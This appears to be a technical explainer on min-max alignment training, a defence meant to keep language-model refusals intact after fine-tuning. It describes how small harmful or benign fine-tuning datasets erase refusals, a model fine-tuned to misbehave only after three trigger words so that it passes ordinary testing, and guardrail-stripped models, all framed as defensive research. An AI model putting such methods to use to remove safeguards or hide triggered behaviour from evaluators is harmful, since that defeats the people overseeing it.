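# Min-max alignment training: making refusal behaviour stable under later fine-tuning

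## What problem is this training meant to solve?

Min-max alignment training is meant to keep a language model refusing harmful requests after it is trained further, which is called fine-tuning. Companies that build chat models train them to refuse requests such as help with fraud or malware, but anyone who later fine-tunes the model can weaken or erase those refusals, sometimes without meaning to. To try to prevent this, the developer adds a step to safety training before releasing the model. The developer searches for the small internal changes that would damage refusal most, and trains the model to refuse in spite of them. The method is called min-max because one part of the optimisation maximises the damage and the other minimises it.

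### How a model learns to refuse

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to calculate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, including harmful text, and has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

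Models learn to refuse in a second phase, alignment, for which developers mostly use two techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones those people prefer. Meta used both to align Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly released model with seven billion parameters.

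The alignment loss measures how well alignment has worked on a given set of safety data, mostly harmful prompts paired with refusals. It is the model's average prediction loss on those pairs, so it falls as the model gives the refusals a higher probability.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, such as a company's customer-service conversations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a search for an update Δθ to the aligned weights θ that makes the dataset's answers as probable as possible given their prompts. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which requires far fewer computing resources. Because these matrices still change what the model computes, *Security in the Fine-Tuning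 Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats both methods as fine-tuning.

This objective has no term for refusal. If the new data contains no harmful prompts, the update can break the model's refusals without worsening its score. If the data contains harmful prompts with compliant answers, the objective rewards breaking those refusals, and networks of this size have enough parameters to fit almost any data. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why harmless data might also damage refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network learned for an old one. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a dataset of helpful answers pushes the model towards complying with everything. They did not test one explanation against the other.

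### The first results, and a recent one

Their experiments, published in October 2023, made the problem widely known. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune over the internet. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

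| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

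An epoch is one pass through the data. The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than twenty cents. On Llama-2 it took five weight updates, whereas alignment training had used thousands or millions of examples. Qi and colleagues inferred from this contrast that existing safety training changes models only superficially. The harmful examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had become willing to follow harmful instructions in general, beyond those they were trained on.

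Fine-tuning on the "obedient agent" examples weakened the model's refusals, even though the examples contained nothing harmful. Each one assigned the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent and showed it answering an innocent request with an eager opening phrase.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly did the least damage, but these cases are in one respect the most awkward because nobody involved intends any harm. Higher learning rates (larger steps) and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while more epochs did not reliably do so.

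Both models are now old, but newer models have the same weakness. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of up to about eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, with each attack's settings tuned separately for each model. On a scale from 0 (no useful compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (full compliance), every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it, while largely keeping its general ability. Li and colleagues' own tests again showed that fine-tuning on purely benign samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

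### Who controls the training run

A defender's options depend on where the fine-tuning happens. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on its own computers, and the customer can use the result but has no direct access to its parameters. Even so, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief (2024), this brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could choose was the number of epochs.

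A provider in this position has several chances to intervene. It can screen the data, add safety examples to it, or test the finished model before handing it over. Qi and colleagues tried all of these and found each one useful and leaky:

- **Screening.** OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of 100 plainly harmful answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught every example in that set but none of the obedient-agent examples.
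- **Adding safety data.** Mixing 100 safe examples into 100 harmful ones brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate down from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.
- **Testing afterwards.** A model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave only after three "magic words" scored 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% once they added the words.

None of these chances exists with open weights, because whoever downloads the parameters chooses the data, the loss function, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural asymmetry, because the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls every update after that. A developer can still simulate an attack before release. OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the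 worst case (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, August 2025). Such a test informs the decision to release, but it doesn't protect the model afterwards.

Open weights matter more in late 2026 than they did when this research began, because the models are now so capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capability as of October. People also routinely strip the safeguards from these models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their guardrails.

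Defences that intervene during fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards, need a provider who controls the run. Min-max alignment training needs no such control because it builds the defence into the weights before release. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that defences of this kind therefore apply to both fine-tuning services and open-weight models. Open-weight models are a much harder test, because the provider of a service can add screening and the other measures, while in a published model the training has to work alone.

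### What a defence must deliver

Early papers each defined success differently. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) proposed a common standard. It assumes an attacker whose budget of training steps is too small to train a comparable model from scratch, and it calls a model immunised if it meets four conditions.

To define **resistance** to an attack, the defender picks a measure of harmfulness and sets a threshold for the most harm they will accept. Strong resistance means that harmful fine-tuning never pushes the model over the threshold, however many steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance means only that crossing it takes many steps, ideally more than the attacker can run.

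**Stability** requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as it would without the defence, and to be no easier to trick with clever prompts.

**Generalisation** is necessary because the defender will almost never have the attacker's data. A defence generalises in the weaker sense if it holds against new examples of a kind of harm the defender trained against. It generalises in the stronger sense if it also holds against other kinds of harm, for example if a defence built on toxic text also withstands fine-tuning on answers to dangerous questions.

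**Trainability** means that the model still learns harmless tasks in roughly the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues mark this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune would be protected from attackers too. They still want it, partly because a defence that blocks ordinary work would give people with no bad intentions a motive to break it.

A defence against harmful fine-tuning that simply makes the weights hard to change will also obstruct harmless fine-tuning, because the two use the same algorithm and differ only in their data.

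Whether a defence counts as successful also depends on the threshold. Under a strict threshold, the attacked model must be no more harmful than the aligned model was before the attack. Under a lenient one, it need only be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. A method that halves the harm done by an attack meets the lenient threshold but may fall far short of the strict one. Rosati and colleagues do not regard meeting the lenient threshold as a real defence, though they accept it as a first research goal on difficult datasets.

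They also ask researchers to test their own defences against strong attacks, since a defence can look strong only because the attack was weak. They want these tests to use large harmful datasets and learning rates that range from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it.

### Measuring harm and usefulness

Researchers measure harm by giving the model harmful prompts that were not in its training data and grading the answers automatically. The harmful score is the share of answers that a moderation model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, marks as unsafe. The StrongREJECT score, which Hossain and colleagues used for the result above, grades each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a vague or muddled answer scores low. On both measures, a lower score means a safer model.

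The two measures are not interchangeable with each other or with the harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues compared how much tampering raised StrongREJECT with how much it raised three other safety benchmarks, and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. The measures mostly move in the same direction, but a figure from one paper cannot be converted into a figure from another.

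Usefulness has to be tested separately from safety, because a defence could otherwise get a perfect safety score by producing a model that refuses everything or writes gibberish. Some papers report accuracy on the task for which they fine-tuned the model. Others use a general exam such as MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions on knowledge and reasoning.

The attacker's success needs the same check. Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every harmful request but can no longer help with any of them. Hossain and colleagues found that some of these models still score as harmful on StrongREJECT, even though it takes answer quality into account. They therefore counted an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than a tenth. Zloczower and colleagues define an attack as aiming for a model that is harmful and still capable. A defence can therefore succeed by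 preventing either outcome, and min-max alignment training aims to prevent the model from becoming harmful.

### The idea in plain words

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse with its current weights, but later fine-tuning will change those weights. Min-max alignment training therefore teaches the model to keep refusing even under a small internal change chosen to make refusal least likely. At each step, the developer looks for such a change. Depending on the method, it may be to the signals passing between the model's layers, to a few chosen layers, or to the weights themselves. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with that change in place, and repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

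If this training works, the released model sits inside a safety basin, a region of weights where it continues to refuse. When a user fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose, its weights will change, but the refusals should survive. The defender has to guess how far later training will move the weights, but not what data an attacker will use. With open weights, though, the attacker can choose how far to move them.

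## Is there a region of weights within which a model stays safe?

Researchers test whether released models already sit in a safety basin by changing their weights directly, without training, and checking at each step whether the models still refuse harmful requests. Models keep refusing across a surprisingly large region when the changes are random, but refusals fail after a far smaller change in the directions that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights.

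### Drawing a safety landscape

A model with seven billion weights is a single point in a space of seven billion dimensions. Nobody can plot such a space, so researchers plot what happens along a line through it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, start from the aligned weights θ, choose a direction d and calculate

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

for a range of values of α. Here S is a measure of harmful behaviour. They use the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. The number α sets how far the model moves along the line, so f(0) is the score of the released model. With two directions the plot becomes a surface.

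They use two kinds of direction. A random direction has every entry drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. An interpolation direction is the difference between two sets of weights, such as a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, so the line runs from one model to the other.

Random directions need rescaling before they give comparable plots, because layers differ in the size of their weights and a change that hardly matters in one layer could badly damage another. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale the random change in each layer i to the length of that layer's weights, replacing dᵢ with (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖. Setting α = 0.1 then changes every layer by a tenth of the length of its weights.

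### The basin in four open models

Peng and colleagues drew these landscapes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. At each point they gave the altered model the first 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase.

All four landscapes had the same shape. Near the released weights, the attack success rate stayed about as low as in the original model, but beyond a certain distance it rose abruptly, almost in a step. The depth and width of the flat region varied between models, and Llama-2-13B-Chat had a wider one than the 7B version. The flatness surprised Peng and colleagues. Since a handful of harmful examples can undo a model's alignment, they had reason to expect that even small changes to the released weights would make the model unsafe.

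Searching for refusal phrases is a crude way to grade answers, because gibberish contains no refusal and so counts as a success for the attacker. Gibberish accounts for some of the rise in measured attack success at the edge of the basin. When Peng and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for a tutorial on computer viruses, its answers at α = −0.5 and α = 0.5 were meaningless. At α = −0.25, however, it wrote fluent guidelines for creating a virus and still solved a simple arithmetic problem. The model can therefore be both harmful and coherent outside the basin, before its output collapses. In the opposite direction, at α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but failed the arithmetic problem, so a model can also keep refusing after it has stopped being useful.

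The basin also appeared when the moderation model Llama Guard 2 was the judge, and when the harmful instructions of Qi and colleagues replaced AdvBench. But it depended on the requests being plainly worded. With jailbreak prompts, which people or programs write to get past a model's refusals, slight changes to the weights sharply altered the attack success rate, and some of the altered models were much safer than the released one.

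### VISAGE, a score for the landscape

To compare models, Peng and colleagues condense the landscape into a score called VISAGE. It is the average safety margin over the sampled points:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) < S_max.

S_max is the worst possible score, which is 100 for an attack success rate in per cent. The change is capped at 0.5 because models break completely once it exceeds half the length of the weights. Results are averaged over three random directions because three gave nearly the same result as eight.

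A model that refused every prompt over the whole range would score 100. The condition S(α) < S_max leaves out points where every attack succeeds, so the score reflects the depth of the basin more than its width. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead treats VISAGE, averaged over 100 directions, as a measure of the basin's volume, and defines the basin as the connected region around the aligned weights where attack success stays below a threshold.

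Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE to predict how well a model's safety would survive fine-tuning, regardless of the data used. They tested this by fully fine-tuning two of the models on harmful examples for five epochs. The table gives attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench prompts.

| Model | VISAGE | As released | 10 harmful examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
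| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

This comparison is weak evidence that VISAGE can predict the result of fine-tuning. The model with the higher score did stay safer, but with only two models, the predicted order would occur half the time by chance. Their safety never differed by more than four points, and ten examples were enough to make both unsafe. Llama-2 was also slightly safer before fine-tuning. Elsewhere, the same paper gives Vicuna a VISAGE score of 77.37, which narrows the gap between the two models' scores.

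The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's score from 74.11 to 20.78, but lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's only from 85.32 to 80.68. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the system prompt, so a basin that exists only with the prompt offers little protection for open-weight models.

Other researchers now use VISAGE to compare defences. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.1 after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Vaccine, a min-max method that perturbs hidden embeddings, raised the score modestly to 28.8, while the paper's own technique for restoring safety raised it to 56.1.

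### Leaving the basin

Fine-tuning moves the weights within a tiny part of the available space, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to that part, so it cannot show the path that fine-tuning takes. Peng and colleagues therefore saved Llama-2-7B-Chat after each epoch of training on 100 harmful examples and plotted the saved models on the line from the aligned weights to the final ones. Each epoch moved the model further from its starting point, and it eventually left the flat region. When they mixed 100 safe examples into the harmful data, the model stayed inside the region and its attack success rate remained close to zero.

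They conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the weights stay within the basin. This is true almost by definition, since the basin is the region where the model is safe. It would be more useful to know how far the basin extends in the direction a particular training run takes, which sampling random directions does not measure.

### Random, worst and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Dong and colleagues compared these directions in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025), which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*.

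They too found basins along random directions, regions within which a model performs almost identically and outside which it loses its abilities. In their account, pre-training creates a basin for basic capabilities, and later training creates smaller basins inside it for particular ones such as mathematics, coding and safety. Peng and colleagues had concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety, after finding that Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed gradually and in some subjects peaked slightly away from the released weights. But they tested only one model along one direction, which is weak evidence for a claim about capabilities in general.

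Chen and colleagues also found that basins grow with model size, so larger models tolerate more random noise. The wider basin of Llama-2-13B-Chat fits this pattern.

A few plotted lines cannot establish that most directions are flat, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They drew directions at random, checked whether each one formed a basin, and used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower confidence limit on the true proportion that do. For example, if only 90% of directions were flat, the chance of drawing 44 flat ones in a row would be 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. A run of 44 successes would therefore give 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are flat.

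With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions form a strict basin, meaning performance does not drop, when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 is added to each weight. Over n weights, the noise has a total length of about σ√n, which is roughly 840 for seven billion weights.

The test does not measure the worst direction, the one that damages performance fastest. Chen and colleagues tested that direction separately and found no flat region. Performance dropped abruptly in every model, large or small. An attacker does not have to choose directions at random, so a result that holds for more than 90% of them, or even 99.9%, may not hold for the one an attack follows.

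Actual fine-tuning falls between a random direction and the worst one. Training on harmless data behaves more like a random direction, whereas adversarial fine-tuning moves along nearly the worst one. In one comparison, a harmful run moved the weights by only 0.071, while the basin extended about 251 along random directions, some 3,500 times as far. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the random basin, since σ = 0.01 implies 840 rather than 251, but the harmful run was thousands of times shorter than either figure.

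For harmless fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues argue that a run that stays inside the basin should preserve the model's existing capabilities. Safety often degrades more than this suggests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on just 100 benign examples from the Alpaca dataset raised the attack success rate of a Llama-3 instruct model to 75.4%. A version with additional safety training went from 0% to 59.6%. Two other skills that the researchers had taught the model declined much less under the same fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that as safety deteriorated during benign fine-tuning, the weights drifted steadily along what the paper calls danger directions, while their position along safety directions stayed the same.

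These results affect which weight changes a defence should train against. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training prepares a model for changes in random directions, while min-max alignment training prepares it for the worst-case directions, in which safety drops sharply. The two aims partly overlap, since Chen and colleagues also prove that the size of the random basin (the region in which a model stays safe under random weight changes) limits the damage any fine-tuning can do.

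### The narrow basin of AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe the basin as narrow. They define the alignment direction as the aligned weights minus the weights of the corresponding unaligned base model. They fine-tune the aligned model on harmful data to obtain a harmful direction, and measure how far the model can move along each direction before it becomes unsafe.

| Model | Tolerated movement, alignment direction | Tolerated movement, harmful direction | Ratio |
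|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

On this evidence, the safe region extends only a fraction as far in the harmful direction as in the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues go further, saying that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly destroys safety. They support this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the harmful and alignment directions in Llama-2-7B averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions.

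Both numbers are too close to zero to be very informative. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Peng and colleagues use a formula in which the typical similarity of two random directions is √(2/(πn)) for n weights, or about 0.00001 for seven billion. More importantly, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and models tolerate large random changes. Most perpendicular directions must therefore be safe, and the claim can hold only for particular ones, such as those that harmful fine-tuning takes.

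Yang and colleagues used their observation to build a defence, AsFT, which penalises movement perpendicular to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with harmful examples as a tenth of the data, the penalty cut the harmful score from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy at 84.3%. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not help.

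This comparison does not isolate the direction as the cause. Penalizing all movement perpendicular to one direction restrains nearly every update, while penalizing movement along that direction restrains almost none, so smaller updates overall could account for much of the benefit. Better evidence comes from a variant that uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning away from them. Its average harmful score was 9.0%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% for the full method. Avoiding specific directions therefore helps, but it achieves only about half of the full method's improvement.

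There may also be no single direction to protect. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reviews findings that safe behaviour involves several directions, and that these overlap heavily with the directions a model uses for general learning. If so, no penalty can fully protect safety without also interfering with new tasks.

### How a basin can be both wide and narrow

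The wide basin in random directions and the narrow one in AsFT are compatible because a random step spreads its length over all the dimensions. In n dimensions, a random step of length r typically moves the model by only r/√n along any one direction fixed in advance. For seven billion weights and a step of length 251, that is 0.003.

The harmful fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights only 0.071, but entirely in the harmful direction. It moved the model more than twenty times as far in that direction as the much larger random step would have. A model can stay safe after the random step because almost none of that step is in a harmful direction.

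*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also proves that if safety is sensitive to only a small set of directions, a random update will almost never overlap with them, but real fine-tuning updates do. The paper fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, from harmless to openly harmful, and compares the weight changes with the directions to which the models' alignment was most sensitive. Under full fine-tuning, greater overlap was associated with more harmful answers. With LoRA the relationship was unclear, so overlap is at best a partial explanation of when safety breaks.

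### Is the basin an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring?

One objection is that the basin's flat floor and steep wall come from the way researchers score answers, which counts each one as either a refusal or not. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers change smoothly as the weights move. A landscape drawn with these probabilities instead of graded answers is also smooth, with no flat floor or steep wall.

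*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives a condition under which a model's answer to a multiple-choice question cannot change. If the chosen answer leads its nearest rival by a margin μ in log-probability, the choice stays the same as long as every answer's log-probability changes by less than μ/2. Within that limit, the score stays constant even if the probabilities change.

Refusals can behave in the same way. A model might open its answer with a refusal with probability 0.99 and comply otherwise. If a change to the weights lowers the probability of refusal to 0.60, the prediction loss on the refusal rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but a program that always picks the most likely opening still produces a refusal. Peng and colleagues generated answers this way. A user whose software samples from the probabilities would now get compliance 40% of the time.

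Chen and colleagues accept that likelihood gives a smoother picture, but argue for plotting task performance because it is what matters to people who use a model. There is also evidence that right-or-wrong scoring alone does not create a basin. Peng and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-Chat's MMLU answers this way and found gradual slopes, and the basins that Chen and colleagues found grew with model size under the same kind of scoring.

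The reply is partly right, because a model that keeps refusing is safer than one that does not, whatever its internal probabilities. But a pass-or-fail landscape has the same value at the centre of the basin as just inside the edge, so it cannot show how close a model is to failing. The alignment loss can, because it rises well before the first refusal fails. Min-max alignment training uses this smooth loss, so it can start strengthening a refusal while the model's answers still look safe.

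## How does min-max alignment training work?

At each training step, the developer uses a single gradient calculation to estimate which small change would damage refusals most. This requires little enough computation to be practical for large models, but the estimate can miss the worst change, and the training covers only changes up to a size that the developer fixes in advance.

### The objective

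When Zloczower and colleagues compared fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, they found that several, including Vaccine, fit one template, which they call a robust-alignment basin. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λ L_c(θ).

Here δ is a change to the model, and the perturbation set Δ contains all the changes the model should withstand. Δ is usually a ball containing every change whose L2 norm (its ordinary length) is at most the radius ρ. The first term is then the loss under the most damaging change in the ball. The notation θ + δ describes changes to the weights, but methods such as Vaccine instead add δ to the hidden embeddings that pass between layers.

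L_c is the capability loss, the model's average prediction loss on ordinary tasks, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the easiest solution would be a model that refuses every prompt.

In this template, L_align is the sum of L_s, the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and L_c, the capability loss. Capability therefore counts twice, once under the worst change to the weights and once at the weights the developer will release. Some methods count it only once. For example, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures it only at the unperturbed weights. In the derivations below, L stands for the refusal loss L_s alone.

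### Adversarial training and SAM

The objective combines two older ideas. The first came from image recognition, where a classifier can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated defending against such changes as a min-max problem. For each training image, they searched a set of small changes for the one that raised the loss most, then trained the network on the altered image. This approach is attractive because a small loss for every change in the set guarantees that none of them can fool the network. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, and 46% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

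Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, perturbed the weights instead. They wanted networks to do better on unseen data, rather than to defend against an attacker, and earlier research had linked this to flat minima, where the loss stays low as the weights move. Their method, SAM, minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. It reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

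Fan and colleagues then connected SAM to fine-tuning attacks. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, and attackers who restore that knowledge by fine-tuning, which adds an update δ to the weights. If the attacker's loss is exactly the negative of the defender's, the strongest attack of length ρ is the solution to SAM's inner maximisation.

For refusals, the two losses are not exact opposites. The maximisation searches for changes that make refusals unlikely, whereas an attacker wants fluent harmful answers. A change that turns the output into gibberish also raises the refusal loss, so some of the training may teach the model to resist changes that no attacker would want.

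### Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that tolerates changes to its weights also tolerates changes to its inputs. They started with a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, while changing the weights gives (W + δ)x = Wx + δx. Both changes shift the layer's output, so later layers trained to handle one kind of shift may also handle the other.

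They prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. Each example has one reliable feature, which a small change to the input cannot flip, and many weak features of average strength a, which a small change can flip. Adversarial training and SAM both make the classifier rely more on the reliable feature. Adversarial training with radius ε multiplies that feature's relative weight by a/(a − ε), and SAM by about 1 + ⅔ε². For a = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM raises it by less than 1%. The radii are not directly comparable, because adversarial training perturbs inputs and SAM perturbs weights, but SAM would need a much larger radius to have the same effect.

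Their experiments show the same ordering. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (ordinary training) | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training (L2) | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM gave substantial protection without reducing ordinary accuracy, but less than half as much protection as training on the attack itself. On a small language model that classified film reviews, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-level attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and that of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

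These experiments altered inputs and did not fine-tune the defended networks, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. The algebra is more directly useful because it explains how training on perturbed embeddings could protect against changes to the weights. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by δ, the layer's output for input x shifts by δx. A model that withstands every output shift of that size will also withstand this one.

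### Finding the worst change with one gradient

Searching billions of weights for the true maximum would cost too much, so SAM approximates the loss near θ by a straight line. Let g be the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. For a small change δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ,

where gᵀδ multiplies each slope by the change in the corresponding weight and adds up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g. Since δ can be no longer than ρ, the worst change under this approximation is

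δ* = ρ g / ‖g‖.

Substituting it back turns the worst-case loss into

L(θ + δ*) ≈ L(θ) + ρ‖g‖.

Suppose a model has only two weights and its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.1, the worst change is (0.06, 0.08), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

### The algorithm

One training step on the weights goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful prompts paired with refusals. Run the model on it (the forward pass) and calculate the gradient g (the backward pass).
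2. Scale the gradient to length ρ to get δ*, and add it to the weights.
3. Run a second forward and backward pass on the same batch with the perturbed weights. Call the resulting gradient g′.
4. Remove δ*, and update the original weights using g′ and the gradient of the capability loss: θ ← θ − η(g′ + λ∇L_c(θ)), where η is the learning rate.

After training, the developer discards the perturbations and releases an ordinary model that costs no more to run.

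According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, SAM doubles the training time and needs memory for an extra copy of the weights. Perturbing only the small matrices that LoRA adds saves memory, but confines the perturbations to a narrow subspace determined by those matrices. When they tried this on the language model T5-base, the loss stayed very flat as they changed the LoRA matrices but rose sharply as they changed the full weights. An attacker who has the model's weights can fine-tune all of them, so flatness in the LoRA subspace alone is weak protection.

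The fourth step makes another approximation. Because δ* depends on θ, the exact gradient of L(θ + δ*) has an extra term with second derivatives, which Foret and colleagues leave out to save time. In a test on CIFAR-10, the updates with and without this term pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged as the network neared convergence. Training without the term gave a lower final test error, but they could not explain why.

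### How the gradient penalty becomes a curvature penalty

The approximate objective, L(θ) + ρ‖g‖, penalises steep slopes. Curvature enters when the developer minimises it. Let v = g/‖g‖ be the direction of the gradient, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. As Fan and colleagues show, the derivative of ‖g‖ is Hv, so the gradient of the whole objective is

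g + ρHv.

The algorithm gets this curvature term without ever calculating H. At the perturbed weights, the gradient is

g′ = ∇L(θ + ρv) ≈ g + ρHv,

so the second pass already includes it.

A more exact expansion of the loss adds a term for curvature along the gradient:

L(θ + δ*) ≈ L(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² vᵀHv.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* that the gradient term outweighs the curvature term for most of training, so SAM mainly shrinks gradients until they are small enough for curvature to matter. Their alternative sets the radius to about σ/‖g‖, up to a cap, to hold the predicted first-order rise in the loss at a fixed value σ. Training then mainly reduces curvature.

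At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so how fast the loss rises depends only on curvature. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, show that the worst rise within radius ρ is about ½ρ²λ₁, where λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They prove that SAM gradually lowers λ₁ if every gradient uses the whole dataset, because the gradient comes to line up with that direction. If every gradient uses a single example, SAM instead lowers the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

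This difference matters for refusals because harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly the worst direction. Training could lower the average curvature substantially and still leave that direction steep. In practice, developers use batches of intermediate size, for which alignment with the most curved direction is not guaranteed. The proofs also assume a very small radius and learning rate. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that in real networks SAM's perturbation does not line up well with the most curved direction, which limits how much sharpness it removes.

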